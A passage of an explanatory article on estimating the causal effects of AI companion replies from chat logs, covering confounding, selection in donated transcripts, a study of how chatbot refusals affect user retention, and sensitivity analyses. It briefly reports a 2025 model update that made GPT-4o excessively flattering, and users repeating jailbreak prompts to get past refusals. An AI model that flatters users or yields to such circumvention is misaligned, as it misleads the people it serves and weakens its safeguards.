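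The final reply is then supportive for 750 of the users in worse spirits and 500 of those in better spirits. Of these 1,250 users, 600 (48%) are well a week later, compared with 400 of the other 750 (53%). Support appears to do harm because unhappy users sought it out. If the analyst uses the first version as the index reply, 50% of users are well whether or not that version was supportive, which correctly shows no effect.

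### Who uses companions, and who shares the chats

Zhang and colleagues asked their 1,131 Character.AI users how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters, which chat logs don't record. The answers showed that smaller networks were linked to companionship use (coefficient for network size −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to −0.01), more willingness to tell chatbots personal things (−0.10, −0.16 to −0.04), and much lower wellbeing (0.49, 0.41 to 0.56).

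The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others depends on which variables the model includes. It was 0.48 after adjustment for how intensively people used chatbots, but only 0.22 (0.00 to 0.44) when the model included network size instead of intensity. The two models differ in more than one way, so network size may not explain the whole drop. An analyst with only the logs couldn't have fitted the second model. Network size, length of use, age, gender and relationship status together explained about 3% of the variation in who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, so most of what leads people to use them for company is still unknown.

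Outside researchers see only the chats that people agree to share, which introduces a second kind of selection. Of the 1,131 participants, 237 (21%) donated their histories for an extra $20. Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict who would donate. The last column below shows the change in the odds of donating for a one-unit increase in a predictor, or for being single, calculated from their coefficients.

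| Characteristic | Coefficient (95% interval) | Change in odds of donating |
|---|---|---|
| Higher wellbeing | −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.07) | −17% |
| More self-disclosure to chatbots | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.57) | +46% |
| More intensive use | −0.57 (−0.75 to −0.38) | −43% |
| Longer time on the platform | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.42) | +28% |
| Single | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.72) | +49% |

Donors were unhappier than other participants and more open with their chatbots. The regression also shows that they used chatbots less intensively, contrary to one sentence in the supplement. They chose which conversations to donate and could delete sensitive passages first. Because people donate after the conversations, a comforting reply might make someone more willing to share. Donation would then be a collider, caused by both the reply and the user's wellbeing.

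To adjust for this, they used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and allows the unrecorded causes of donating to be correlated with the unrecorded causes of wellbeing. The model is most convincing when at least one variable affects donating but not wellbeing. The equation for donating included length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but all four are also in the equation for wellbeing, so the correction rests largely on assumptions about the statistical distribution of the unrecorded causes. The donation equation also left out self-disclosure and intensity, which were among the strongest predictors of donating.

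### Why complete inputs would be enough

A user's small social network can affect a chatbot's reply only through something the model receives, such as a message about eating alone, a stored memory or the instructions for a persona she chose. The best argument for assuming no unmeasured confounding is that the same is true of every cause of the user's wellbeing.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program called a sampler then picks one at random and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely pieces, and at a temperature of zero it always takes the likeliest. The reply $A$ is therefore a function of three things,

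$$A = g(H, \theta, \varepsilon),$$

where $H$ is the complete context, $\theta$ is the model version and its settings, and $\varepsilon$ is the set of random numbers that the sampler used. Nothing about the user's life affects those random numbers. So among conversations with the same context, model and settings, whether the reply was supportive is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp S \mid H, \theta.$$

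A user may be far lonelier than she reveals. If nothing she typed, said or chose reflects the extra loneliness, it can't have affected the reply, and chance will spread it evenly between users who received supportive replies and users who didn't.

Fresh and Shin doubt that real conversation histories are complete enough for this assumption to hold. They accept that it could hold if the observed history captured everything relevant about the conversation. But they expect real histories to miss a person's changing beliefs, engagement and conversational style, which influence both the later messages and the outcome. In their causal diagram, the person's traits affect the chatbot's next message only through the conversational history, so holding the whole history fixed would block that path. This suggests that their doubt applies to histories that are incomplete or that the analyst has to summarise.

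The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a companion that comforts mainly users who told it about a bereavement last month. If the bereavement was in the model's memory when it wrote the reply, an operator who stored that memory can match on it. If it was no longer in memory, it could have affected the reply only if the user mentioned it or hinted at it again, and that mention or hint would be in the context.

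Fresh and Shin call the assumption strong even when a researcher randomly chooses each message from a set that depends on the history. That seems too cautious, because a user's hidden traits can't influence a random draw. Their other objection, that nearly every long history is unique, is harder to answer.

### Operators and outsiders

The argument has four premises, and an operator is much better placed than an outsider to satisfy them.

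| Premise | Operator with full inputs | Outsider with donated transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply depends only on inputs and chance | True if the inputs cover every component, including routers and safety filters | Equally true, but the outsider doesn't know what the inputs were |
| The data include all those inputs | Possible, if the operator stored them at the time | False for most companions |
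| The remaining variation is chance | True for the first version of a reply at a fixed, non-zero temperature | Uncertain, since settings and discarded versions are usually missing |
| Either kind of reply could have followed | The operator can test it by running the model again | The outsider has to estimate it from other conversations |

Even operators may not satisfy the second premise. Suppose a companion keeps a single memory file for each user and overwrites it after every conversation. An analyst who opens the file in June can't see what the model received in March. The file may also contain facts that the user revealed because of the March reply, so matching on it would be matching on a post-treatment variable. The operator needs to save the exact input to each reply, along with the model version, temperature, persona instructions and any account information that changed how the system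 behaved. For a voice companion, the input includes the audio.

The complete-context argument mostly fails for outsiders. Zhang and colleagues had nearly half a million messages, but they couldn't see Character.AI's moderation rules or design changes during the 26 months their study covers. Donated transcripts still show what people say to companions and how the companions reply. To get a causal estimate from them, however, an analyst has to assume that the missing inputs don't matter, and the argument doesn't justify that assumption.

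### What an embedding loses

Even an operator who has stored everything can't match exactly on all of it, so the usual next step is to reduce the context to an embedding. This can bring back confounding that adjusting for the full record would have removed.

Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they are tired of their job, and another 1,000 say that they are tired of everything. The chatbot gives a supportive reply to 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. Without support, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would be well a week later. Support raises the chance of being well by 5 percentage points in both groups.

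| Message | Index reply | Conversations | Well a week later | Share well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired of the job | Supportive | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Tired of the job | Other | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Tired of everything | Supportive | 700 | 315 | 45% |
| Tired of everything | Other | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Both | Supportive | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
| Both | Other | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

An analyst who compares users with the same message finds the correct effect of +5 points. If the embedding gives the two messages almost the same numbers, the analyst compares the last two rows instead and gets −3. This estimate is wrong, even though the log contained everything the model received and chance decided each reply, because the embedding discarded a difference between the messages that affected the model's replies.

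However, a summary is enough if it preserves the probability of a supportive reply, by the propensity-score theorem from the previous section. In this example, that probability alone (0.3 or 0.7) would separate the two groups perfectly, whereas an embedding with a thousand numbers might not.

### Refusals as accidental experiments

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in how a chatbot's replies are sampled to estimate whether people stop talking to it after it refuses a request. Kireyev analysed 354,127 conversations from two public collections, covering 15 models in 19 combinations of model and conversation pool. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds conversations from a 2023 research demo where people chose a model from a list, and WildChat holds conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models.

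The treatment was a refusal in the chatbot's first reply, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. Language models labelled the refusals. The main analysis used only opening messages that an automated moderation system scored above 0.01 for risky content, because the chatbot rarely refuses other messages.

Analysing the first reply suits the complete-context argument, because only one message precedes it. In one pool, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Each comparison in WildChat used one fixed version of a model, with the same temperature in at least 99.6% of conversations. The LMSYS data are weaker in this respect, because users could change the temperature and the dataset doesn't record their choices.

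Kireyev estimated the ATT of a refusal in four ways. The first matches refused and answered messages with similar moderation scores. This can pair messages as unrelated as a request for Python code to destroy the world and an exam question about a facial nerve. The second also requires the messages to have very similar embeddings. The third is the doubly robust estimator, using the moderation score and an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Its models make predictions only for conversations they weren't fitted to, which guards against overfitting. The fourth uses the same estimator after dropping conversations whose estimated probability of refusal was below 10% or above 90%.

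The next table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of users who sent another message.

| Model | Score matching | Score and text matching | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Doubly robust, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −14.7 | −30.6 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −14.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −8.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −7.0 |
| Koala-13b | −16.0 | −10.6 | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) | −3.5 |
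| Llama-13b, no chat or safety training | −4.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky messages | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) | 9.5 |

For Koala-13b, the raw gap between refused and answered users was 21 points, and the doubly robust estimate reduced it to about 3. Kireyev's explanation is that models tend to refuse risky requests, and people who make them are less likely to continue whatever the reply. The same kind of bias arises when companions comfort people who are already distressed. But matching on text as well as scores gave a gap of 10.6 points, so the data support a large reduction more firmly than they support the figure of 3. Some of the difference between the two estimates may arise because the matched pairs represent only users whose messages had a close counterpart.

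Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Kireyev relabelled the refusals with a different model, six of the seven reductions remained significant, although the confidence intervals in that check didn't account for dependence between conversations. The effect also varied with who was using the model. Refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the share by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky messages.

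GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model for which refusals appeared to increase further messages by more than a trivial amount. The estimate would have been significant if every conversation had come from a different person, but many came from the same people, and allowing for this made the standard error more than six times as large. Kireyev found that 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model generate a new reply, and that 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev paired only conversations from different users, the matched estimate fell from 7.0 points to 1.9 (−3.5 to 7.3). The increase evidently came from users who kept trying to get past the refusal.

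That result is another reason not to treat engagement as wellbeing, and Kireyev doesn't even take a further message as a sign of satisfaction. The study's narrower but useful finding is that chance in a model's replies can support causal estimates from existing logs.

However, chance selects a whole reply, so the effect of one feature is still hard to separate from the effects of the others in that reply. For example, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6.

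### From refusals to personal disclosures

Close matches were scarce even in Kireyev's data. The 537 refusals by the model Vicuna-13b yielded 61 pairs with similar text and scores, and the 2,613 by GPT-3.5 Turbo yielded 739. Many matches arose because people copy the same "jailbreak" prompts, meant to get around a model's restrictions, or resubmit their own. In the three largest WildChat pools, between 77% and 84% of pairs came from a single internet address.

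A message about a father's death contains names, dates and family history, and the companion may also have months of memories about the user, so exact matches are unlikely. Looser matching would find more pairs, but it could pair users whose distress differs in severity, such as someone who is tired of her job and someone who is tired of everything.

The first messages of new users are an exception. Thousands of people must have opened a new account, kept the default character and typed something like "I'm lonely". If the wording, persona, settings and stored data are the same, the model's inputs are identical. Some of these users will be mildly bored and others desperate, but nothing in the input distinguishes them, so the comparison between comforting and other replies is fair. This comparison would cover only brief opening messages, and perhaps not the users operators most want to understand.

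For everyone else, an operator could run the model again instead of searching for a near-duplicate. If the operator runs the same version of the model 100 times on a stored context, with the original settings, and 70 of the replies are supportive, the propensity score is about 0.7. The operator can then weight or group conversations by this score, even if no two are alike. With 100 runs, the typical error in the score is about 5 percentage points, and more runs would reduce it. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations for labelling. At that rate, labelling 100 replies to each of 10,000 contexts would cost roughly $300, plus the cost of generating them.

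Kireyev's *Encanto* example suggests why rerunning the model on the same message could work better than estimating the score from an embedding. The statistical model put the probability of refusal at 0.56 for one of the ten conversations and 0.50 for another, although all ten opened with the same message and GPT-4 Turbo refused in nine of them. Ten conversations are too few to prove that the estimates were wrong, but running GPT-4 Turbo a few hundred more times on that message would have shown whether they were.

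Rerunning the model can't create overlap where there is none. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky messages, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had to exclude it from the main results. The bereaved users left unmatched in the previous section would pose the same problem. The operator would also need to have kept the old model and every input, and to have permission to reuse people's private messages for this purpose.

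The effect may be hard to detect. In Kireyev's study, the outcome came right after the reply, but a user may read hundreds of other messages before a wellbeing survey a week later. If about half the users are well, detecting a 5-percentage-point effect with 80% power takes roughly 1,600 users in each group. Detecting a 1-point effect, which seems more realistic for a single message, takes about 39,000. The design is sound for personal disclosures if the operator has complete inputs and can run the old model, but few operators are likely to have enough survey answers to use it well.

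### Updates, rollouts and counsellors

Operators also change whole models, which affects many replies at once, but a simple before-and-after comparison picks up whatever else changed at the time. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, lists advertising, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand among the things that tend to coincide with a launch. Companies could keep some users on the old version for comparison, but dislike doing so because it is expensive and delays improvements for those users.

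Tribbia's alternative compares users of the same version who use it for different tasks. If an update improves coding more than creative writing, programmers experience a bigger improvement than novelists. The method uses each user's mix of tasks from before the update, because people may shift towards whatever has improved. In simulated data on 100,000 users, it recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect on engagement, compared with 62% when the task mix could change. Tribbia hasn't shown that it works on real users.

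A companion operator could apply the same idea to an update that made replies about bereavement more comforting but left replies about work unchanged. Suppose the share of grieving users who were well rose from 40% to 48% over the following month, while the share of users with work problems who were well rose from 60% to 62%. Comparing the two gains gives an estimated effect of 6 points. But grief often eases with time, and if the grieving users would have gained 7 points anyway, the update added only 1. Tribbia's method requires that users with different interests would have changed similarly without the update, which is less plausible for bereaved people than for programmers.

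An update can also affect users in ways unrelated to how supportive the replies are. Do and colleagues tracked Reddit forums around 19 of the changes they compiled. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% when the change took effect, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for the second figure ran from about −1% to +25%. These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because the researchers generally included a change only if users had reacted badly to it or it had cut off access altogether. Still, a new model might comfort people more skilfully but also upset them because it no longer feels like the companion they knew.

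An update that is later reversed is more informative than one that stays in place, because a coincidental cause would have to start and stop on the same days as the update. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it within days. That was too short a period for a weekly measure of wellbeing, and the update also changed how much the model flattered users, which is different from how much it comforted them.

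Staged rollouts are better if the operator chooses the early users at random. Suppose half the users get a new version that comforts people in 60% of index replies, while the old version does so in 40%. A week later, 52% of the first group and 51% of the second are well. The 1-point difference is a fair estimate of the policy effect. An analyst might also divide it by the 20-point difference in comfort, which gives an effect of 5 points per comforting reply. This treats the rollout as an instrumental variable, something that changes the treatment at random and affects the outcome only through the treatment. But if the new version also gives better advice, or comforts the same users again later in the week, the 5 points will include those benefits. If paying subscribers get the new version first, even the 1-point difference may reflect how subscribers differ from other users.

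Human services offer another source of variation, because the counsellor a client reaches may depend partly on chance. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* examines whether a text-based crisis service should give more conversations to counsellors with certain tendencies, such as using positive language. The analysis characterises each counsellor by their behaviour across many past conversations, rather than asking whether a positive message helped in one conversation. A single difficult client therefore has less influence on how positive the counsellor appears.

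Two sources of bias remain. Some counsellors may get harder cases than others, so their results would look worse for reasons unrelated to their style. If the service gives each new client to whichever counsellor is free, comparing counsellors on the same shift would reduce this bias. A counsellor may also sound more positive because her clients are easier to talk to, and those clients may be easier to satisfy as well. Measuring her style in one set of conversations and her results in another would reduce this second bias. In the crisis service's data, simple comparisons often overestimated how much counsellors' behaviour affected outcomes.

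The nearest equivalent in a companion app is a set of characters that differ in how likely they are to comfort users. Users normally choose their own character, so differences in wellbeing between characters' users would mostly reflect who chose each one. An operator could get closer to the counsellor design by assigning each new user a default character at random and comparing users by that first character, even if they later switched.

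## Testing how much hidden confounding would change the answer

If a companion log lacks the complete inputs to each reply, any estimate from it assumes no unmeasured confounding, which nobody can verify from the log alone. Analysts can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, and then debate whether such a confounder is likely.

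The approach grew out of the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. A 1950 study found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a hidden gene might cause both smoking and cancer. As Ding recounts in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by calculating how strong this confounding would have to be. If smoking did not cause lung cancer, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found believable.

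The effect of one chatbot reply is much smaller, so a much weaker confounder could explain it. In a hypothetical example, an analyst matches 1,000 users who received a supportive reply with 1,000 similar users who received advice.

| | Advised user well | Advised user not well |
|---|---|---|
| Supported user well | 400 pairs | 170 pairs |
| Supported user not well | 130 pairs | 300 pairs |

A week later, 57% of the supported users and 53% of the advised users are well, a difference of 4 percentage points.

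### Rosenbaum's Γ

In 700 pairs both users had the same outcome, so the test uses only the other 300. If support made no difference and a coin toss had decided which user in each pair received it, the supported user would be the one doing well in about 150 of those 300 pairs, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The actual number, 170, is 2.3 standard deviations higher, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

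Matching may not have made the choice as fair as a coin toss. Paul Rosenbaum's method, published in 1987, allows one user in a pair to have had higher odds of support than the other for hidden reasons. Γ (gamma) is the largest ratio between their odds that the analyst allows. In the worst case, the user who was going to be well anyway was always the likelier one to receive support, with probability Γ/(1 + Γ). The test statistic is then

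$$z=\frac{170-300\,\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)}{\sqrt{300\,\Gamma}/(1+\Gamma)}.$$

| Γ | Worst-case probability | Expected pairs favouring support | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 150.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 153.7 | 0.03 |
| 1.08 | 51.9% | 155.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.20 | 54.5% | 163.6 | 0.23 |
| 1.31 | 56.7% | 170.1 | 0.50 |

The result loses significance at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.08, which takes only a tiny difference between two users' chances of receiving support. If one user had a 50% chance and the other a 52% chance, the ratio of their odds would already be 1.083. When Ding applies the same method to matched data on a job training programme, the result stays significant until Γ reaches about 1.23.

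Γ describes a worst case in which the hidden variable predicts almost perfectly which users will be well. Real confounders predict wellbeing much less accurately, so one would have to change the odds of a supportive reply by more than 8% to affect the result as much. A Γ of 1.08 means that the test result is very sensitive to hidden confounding, but it doesn't show that the estimate is biased.

### The E-value

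VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in 2017. It is calculated from the risk ratio, which here is 57/53, or about 1.075. Suppose that support has no effect and that some users have a hidden trait, such as being in better spirits than their messages suggest. Let $R_S$ be how many times as common the trait is among supported users as among the others, and $R_Y$ how many times as likely users with the trait are to be well. The trait can't produce a risk ratio larger than

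$$\frac{R_S\,R_Y}{R_S+R_Y-1}.$$

Setting $R_S$ equal to $R_Y$ and solving for the value that just produces the observed risk ratio gives

$$\text{E-value}=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}=1.075+\sqrt{1.075\times0.075}\approx1.36.$$

To explain away the whole difference, a hidden confounder would need risk ratios of at least 1.36 with both support and wellbeing, given everything the analyst matched on. Either association could be weaker if the other were stronger. In the smoking data that Ding reanalyses, the risk ratio is 10.73 and the E-value is 20.95.

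*Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) recommends reporting a second E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect. The 95% interval for the risk ratio in the 1,000 pairs runs from about 1.01 to 1.14, and the E-value for the lower limit is only 1.12.

Analysts can easily get the wrong E-value from a logistic regression because it produces an odds ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (2025) advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first if at least 15% of people have the outcome. The odds ratio here is 1.18. Using it directly in the formula gives an E-value of 1.63, while using its square root gives 1.39, which is close to the correct figure. The E-value also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. Comparing the shares of users who are *not* well (47% and 43%) gives 1.41 from the same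 data.

### The robustness value and benchmarks

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a confounder's strength by the share of variation it explains. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that hidden confounders would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. "Remaining" means after adjustment for the recorded variables. For a linear regression, the calculation needs only the t-value of the treatment effect and the degrees of freedom:

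$$f=\frac{t}{\sqrt{df}},\qquad RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

In the 1,000 pairs, $t$ is 2.31 and $df$ is 999, so $f$ is 0.073 and the robustness value is 7.1%. A hidden variable with a correlation of about 0.27 with both support and wellbeing within pairs would be strong enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero. It would need to explain only 1.1% of the variation in each to make the effect lose significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

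A hidden confounder can be more strongly related to wellbeing than to who received support, or the reverse. One that explained 10% of the remaining variation in wellbeing and 3% of the variation in who received support could cut the estimate from 4 points to 1. The calculation also covers several hidden confounders acting together, even in non-linear ways. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the calculation to treatments assigned to whole groups, as when an operator changes a persona for everyone who uses it.

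It is hard to judge whether 7% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare hidden confounders with recorded ones, a method they call benchmarking. In their example, a study of villagers in Darfur, people injured in attacks held more favourable attitudes towards peace, and the robustness value is 13.9%. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so the researchers argue that no hidden cause of injury within a village is likely to be stronger than gender. A confounder as strong as gender would leave at least 77% of the estimated effect. A confounder three times as strong would leave at least 32%, but the result might no longer be statistically significant.

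In a companion log, the natural benchmark is the user's recorded mood before the reply. The analyst could estimate how much of the 4 points would remain if a hidden confounder were as strong as recorded mood. Using the hour of the day as the benchmark would be a much weaker test, and Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make results look better than they are.

They also show that the usual informal benchmark, which takes the recorded variable's apparent strength directly from the regression, can be wrong. They simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as the recorded one. The estimate was 0.5 before adjusting for the hidden confounder. The informal benchmark implied that 0.31 would remain after adjusting for it, when the right answer was zero. This happens partly because treatment is a collider, so holding it fixed creates an association between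 the two confounders and distorts the apparent strength of the recorded one. Their formal bounds correct for this. Even a correct benchmark covers only confounders of the chosen strength, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that benchmarking can't rule out omitted confounders.

### Could unrecorded distress be strong enough?

Cinelli and Hazlett express the bias from an omitted variable as its effect on the outcome (impact) multiplied by how much it differs between the groups being compared (imbalance). In the earlier log of 10,000 conversations, distress lowered a user's chance of being well by 30 percentage points. To produce a false benefit of 4 percentage points, unrecorded distress with the same impact would have to be about 13 percentage points more common among the advised users, for example 53% compared with 40% among the others. An imbalance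 of only 4 percentage points would make the result statistically insignificant.

Imbalances of that size are plausible. In the earlier log, wrongly labelling one user in ten as distressed or calm moved the adjusted estimate from +5 to −2.1 points. But that error made support look worse, because the chatbot comforted distressed users more often. If it also did so in the 1,000 pairs, the true effect would be larger than 4 points, with hidden distress masking part of it.

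Hidden distress could explain the benefit away only if the more distressed user in a pair tended to receive advice. This could well happen if the chatbot responds to inner distress with advice, as GPT-4.1 tended to in the data of Chu and colleagues. Γ, the E-value and the robustness value don't depend on the direction of the bias, so the analyst has to work out that direction from how the chatbot behaves.

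### Objections to a single number

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum criticise the E-value in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019). They point out that it rises almost linearly with the effect estimate and argue that it therefore adds no information. They also argue that it may rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that there is no general rule for when an E-value is small enough to worry about.

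Ding, who helped to invent the E-value, concedes that the first objection is partly right, because an E-value adds no information to the risk ratio or its confidence interval. He defends it because it translates the risk ratio into a claim about confounders that people can debate. Readers of the invented study may not know what to make of a risk ratio of 1.075, but they can discuss whether better spirits might be 1.36 times as common among the supported users. This seems a fair defence if they actually have that discussion.

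Papers that report E-values often don't name the confounders they omitted. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 34 of the papers named a specific omitted confounder, and only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) adds that among the papers that called confounding unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence limit. This means that the confidence interval already includes no effect, so no confounder is needed to explain the result.

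VanderWeele and Mathur agree that E-values should have no cut-offs. They want researchers to name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with the associations of measured variables. They also accept that even a large E-value is weak evidence if several important confounders are missing. But they reply to critics that researchers who don't report E-values often don't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Of 69 comparison papers without E-values, 52 apparently didn't.

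Cinelli and Hazlett reject universal thresholds for the robustness value too. They argue that a value of 15% may not be reassuring in a poorly controlled study, while a confounder of that strength may be implausible if researchers know how people came to be treated. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, similarly notes that using such measures usually requires judging directly how large the bias could be. By this reasoning, a robustness value of 7% should worry a researcher with donated transcripts more than an operator who saved the full inputs and found each probability of support by rerunning the model.

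### Why a larger log doesn't help much

The next table shows whether more data would solve the problem by comparing the 1,000 pairs with 100,000 pairs in which the proportions are the same.

| | 1,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in share well | 4 points | 4 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.01 | Practically zero |
| Γ at which significance is lost | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| E-value for the estimate | 1.36 | 1.36 |
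| E-value for the confidence limit | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Robustness value for the estimate | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Robustness value for significance | 1.1% | 6.5% |

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance, so the figures for significance move towards the figures for the estimate but can't pass them. However many pairs the analyst collects with this split, the Γ for significance can't exceed 170/130, or 1.31, because a bias of that size would produce the split by itself.

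Confounding can explain smaller effects even more easily. Suppose that in 100,000 pairs, only the supported user was well in 15,500 and only the advised user was well in 14,500, a difference of 1 percentage point. The p-value would be less than one in a hundred million, yet a Γ of 1.07 would be enough to account for the entire difference. The effect of a single message is probably closer to 1 point than to 4, so an operator with a huge log will often find effects that chance can't plausibly explain but confounding easily could.

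### Negative controls

Sensitivity analysis shows how much bias would matter, but not whether there is any. Negative controls can sometimes detect bias. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't have affected but that shares the real outcome's confounders. If the treated and untreated groups differ on it, something other than the treatment must be responsible.

Ding gives the example of flu vaccination in older people. Observational studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to be hospitalised with flu or pneumonia, or to die, in the following season. Jackson and colleagues checked the period after vaccination but before flu began to spread, when the vaccine should have had little effect, and found an even larger apparent benefit. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. Cornfield and colleagues had used a weaker control when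 they showed that smoking had almost no association with car accidents. There is no obvious reason why a gene that caused both smoking and cancer would also cause car accidents, so this control could have missed it.

The user's mood before the index reply can serve as a negative control outcome, because the reply can't have affected it. The analyst should match on older survey scores and hold back the latest one, since matching on a score makes the groups similar on it by construction. Suppose that the day before the reply, 52% of the supported users and 49% of the advised users in the 1,000 pairs rated themselves well. Support can't have caused that 3-point difference. If its cause has the same effect a week after the reply, only 1 of the 4 points can be attributed to support. The analyst should then add the held-back score to the matching variables.

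Passing the test is less informative. If 300 of the pairs differ in earlier mood, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so even a difference of zero would be compatible with a bias nearly as large as the estimated effect. A user's circumstances could also have changed overnight, which earlier mood would not reflect.

A negative control exposure is a treatment that shares the confounders of the real one but can't affect the outcome. For example, researchers studying how smoking in pregnancy affects a child compare how strongly the child's outcomes are associated with the mother's smoking and with the father's. For the operator of an AI companion, a reply that the model generated but the user never saw is an unusually good negative control.

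In the earlier example of 2,000 users who said they were tired of their job or tired of everything, an embedding that didn't distinguish the two messages led to an estimated effect of −3 points when the true effect was +5. Suppose the model had also generated a second reply to each message from the same inputs, and nobody had read it. The results for the 1,000 users whose displayed reply wasn't supportive would be as follows.

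| Unseen reply | Tired of the job | Tired of everything | Share well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 210 | 210 | 50.0% |
| Other | 490 | 90 | 56.9% |

Supportive replies that users never read appear to lower the share of users who are well by 7 percentage points. An unread reply can't affect wellbeing, so this difference comes from confounding, as the companion sends supportive replies more often when the user is tired of everything. Comparing users who sent the same message removes the false effect.

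The comparison has to hold the displayed reply fixed, since that reply may have its own effect and tends to resemble the unseen one. If the app generated both replies at the time, it should also have chosen at random which to display, because a ranking system that always picked the warmer reply would link the quality of the displayed reply to the kind of reply it discarded.

An operator who has kept the old model and its inputs can generate replies that the user never saw long after the conversation, so this test can be used even for apps that generated only one reply. It mainly tests whether the analyst's summary of the context left out something that affected the model's reply. It can't detect bias from users who regenerated a reply until they liked it, because that selection happened after the model had received its inputs.

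### A recent use with simulated users

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used negative control outcomes to test experiments in which language models play the part of users. An operator might want to test supportive replies on such simulated users instead of real ones. The researchers gave a model a short persona, such as an age and sex, and exposed the same persona to two different interventions. In one experiment, the interventions were statements pushing towards different answers to a political survey question. In two others, they were conversations with an agent that praised or criticised a book or film.

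They then asked the simulated users about traits that an intervention shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and political party. For each persona, they measured the difference between the two sets of answers by the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z\big|P(z\mid A=1,L)-P(z\mid A=0,L)\big|,$$

where $A$ is the intervention, $L$ is the persona and $z$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

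The answers differed substantially across several families of models. Lin and colleagues explain that a language model fills in unstated details about the user from all the text it is given, including the intervention. A comforting message from a companion could likewise lead the model to simulate a sadder user than advice would. The two groups would then contain different kinds of people even though the experimenter had described them identically. Adding details related to the experiment's topic often reduced the difference, but in the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models.

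The study also shows that good controls are hard to choose. In the book experiment, some models' demographic answers barely changed while the estimated effect kept moving as the researchers added details, so those controls probably missed some of the bias. Another control was whether the user had heard of the book, which a conversation about the book could easily affect. Chance also affects the measured distance. Most experiments ran each persona 30 times per intervention, and for a yes-or-no trait with an even split, the distance would average about 0.10 even if nothing had changed. With the five runs per persona that the researchers used for Gemini 3 Flash, it would average about 0.25.

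### Correcting the estimate with two imperfect measures

Proximal methods try to remove the bias from a hidden confounder by using two imperfect measures of it, called proxies. Suppose that, in the log of 10,000 conversations, the analyst doesn't know which users were distressed but has two distress labels for each user. Each label is wrong one time in ten, and the two labels' errors are unrelated.

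| First label | Index reply | Users | Second label is "distressed" | Share well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Supportive | 2,850 | 85.8% | 46.6% |
| Distressed | Other | 1,350 | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Calm | Supportive | 1,650 | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Calm | Other | 4,150 | 11.9% | 69.3% |

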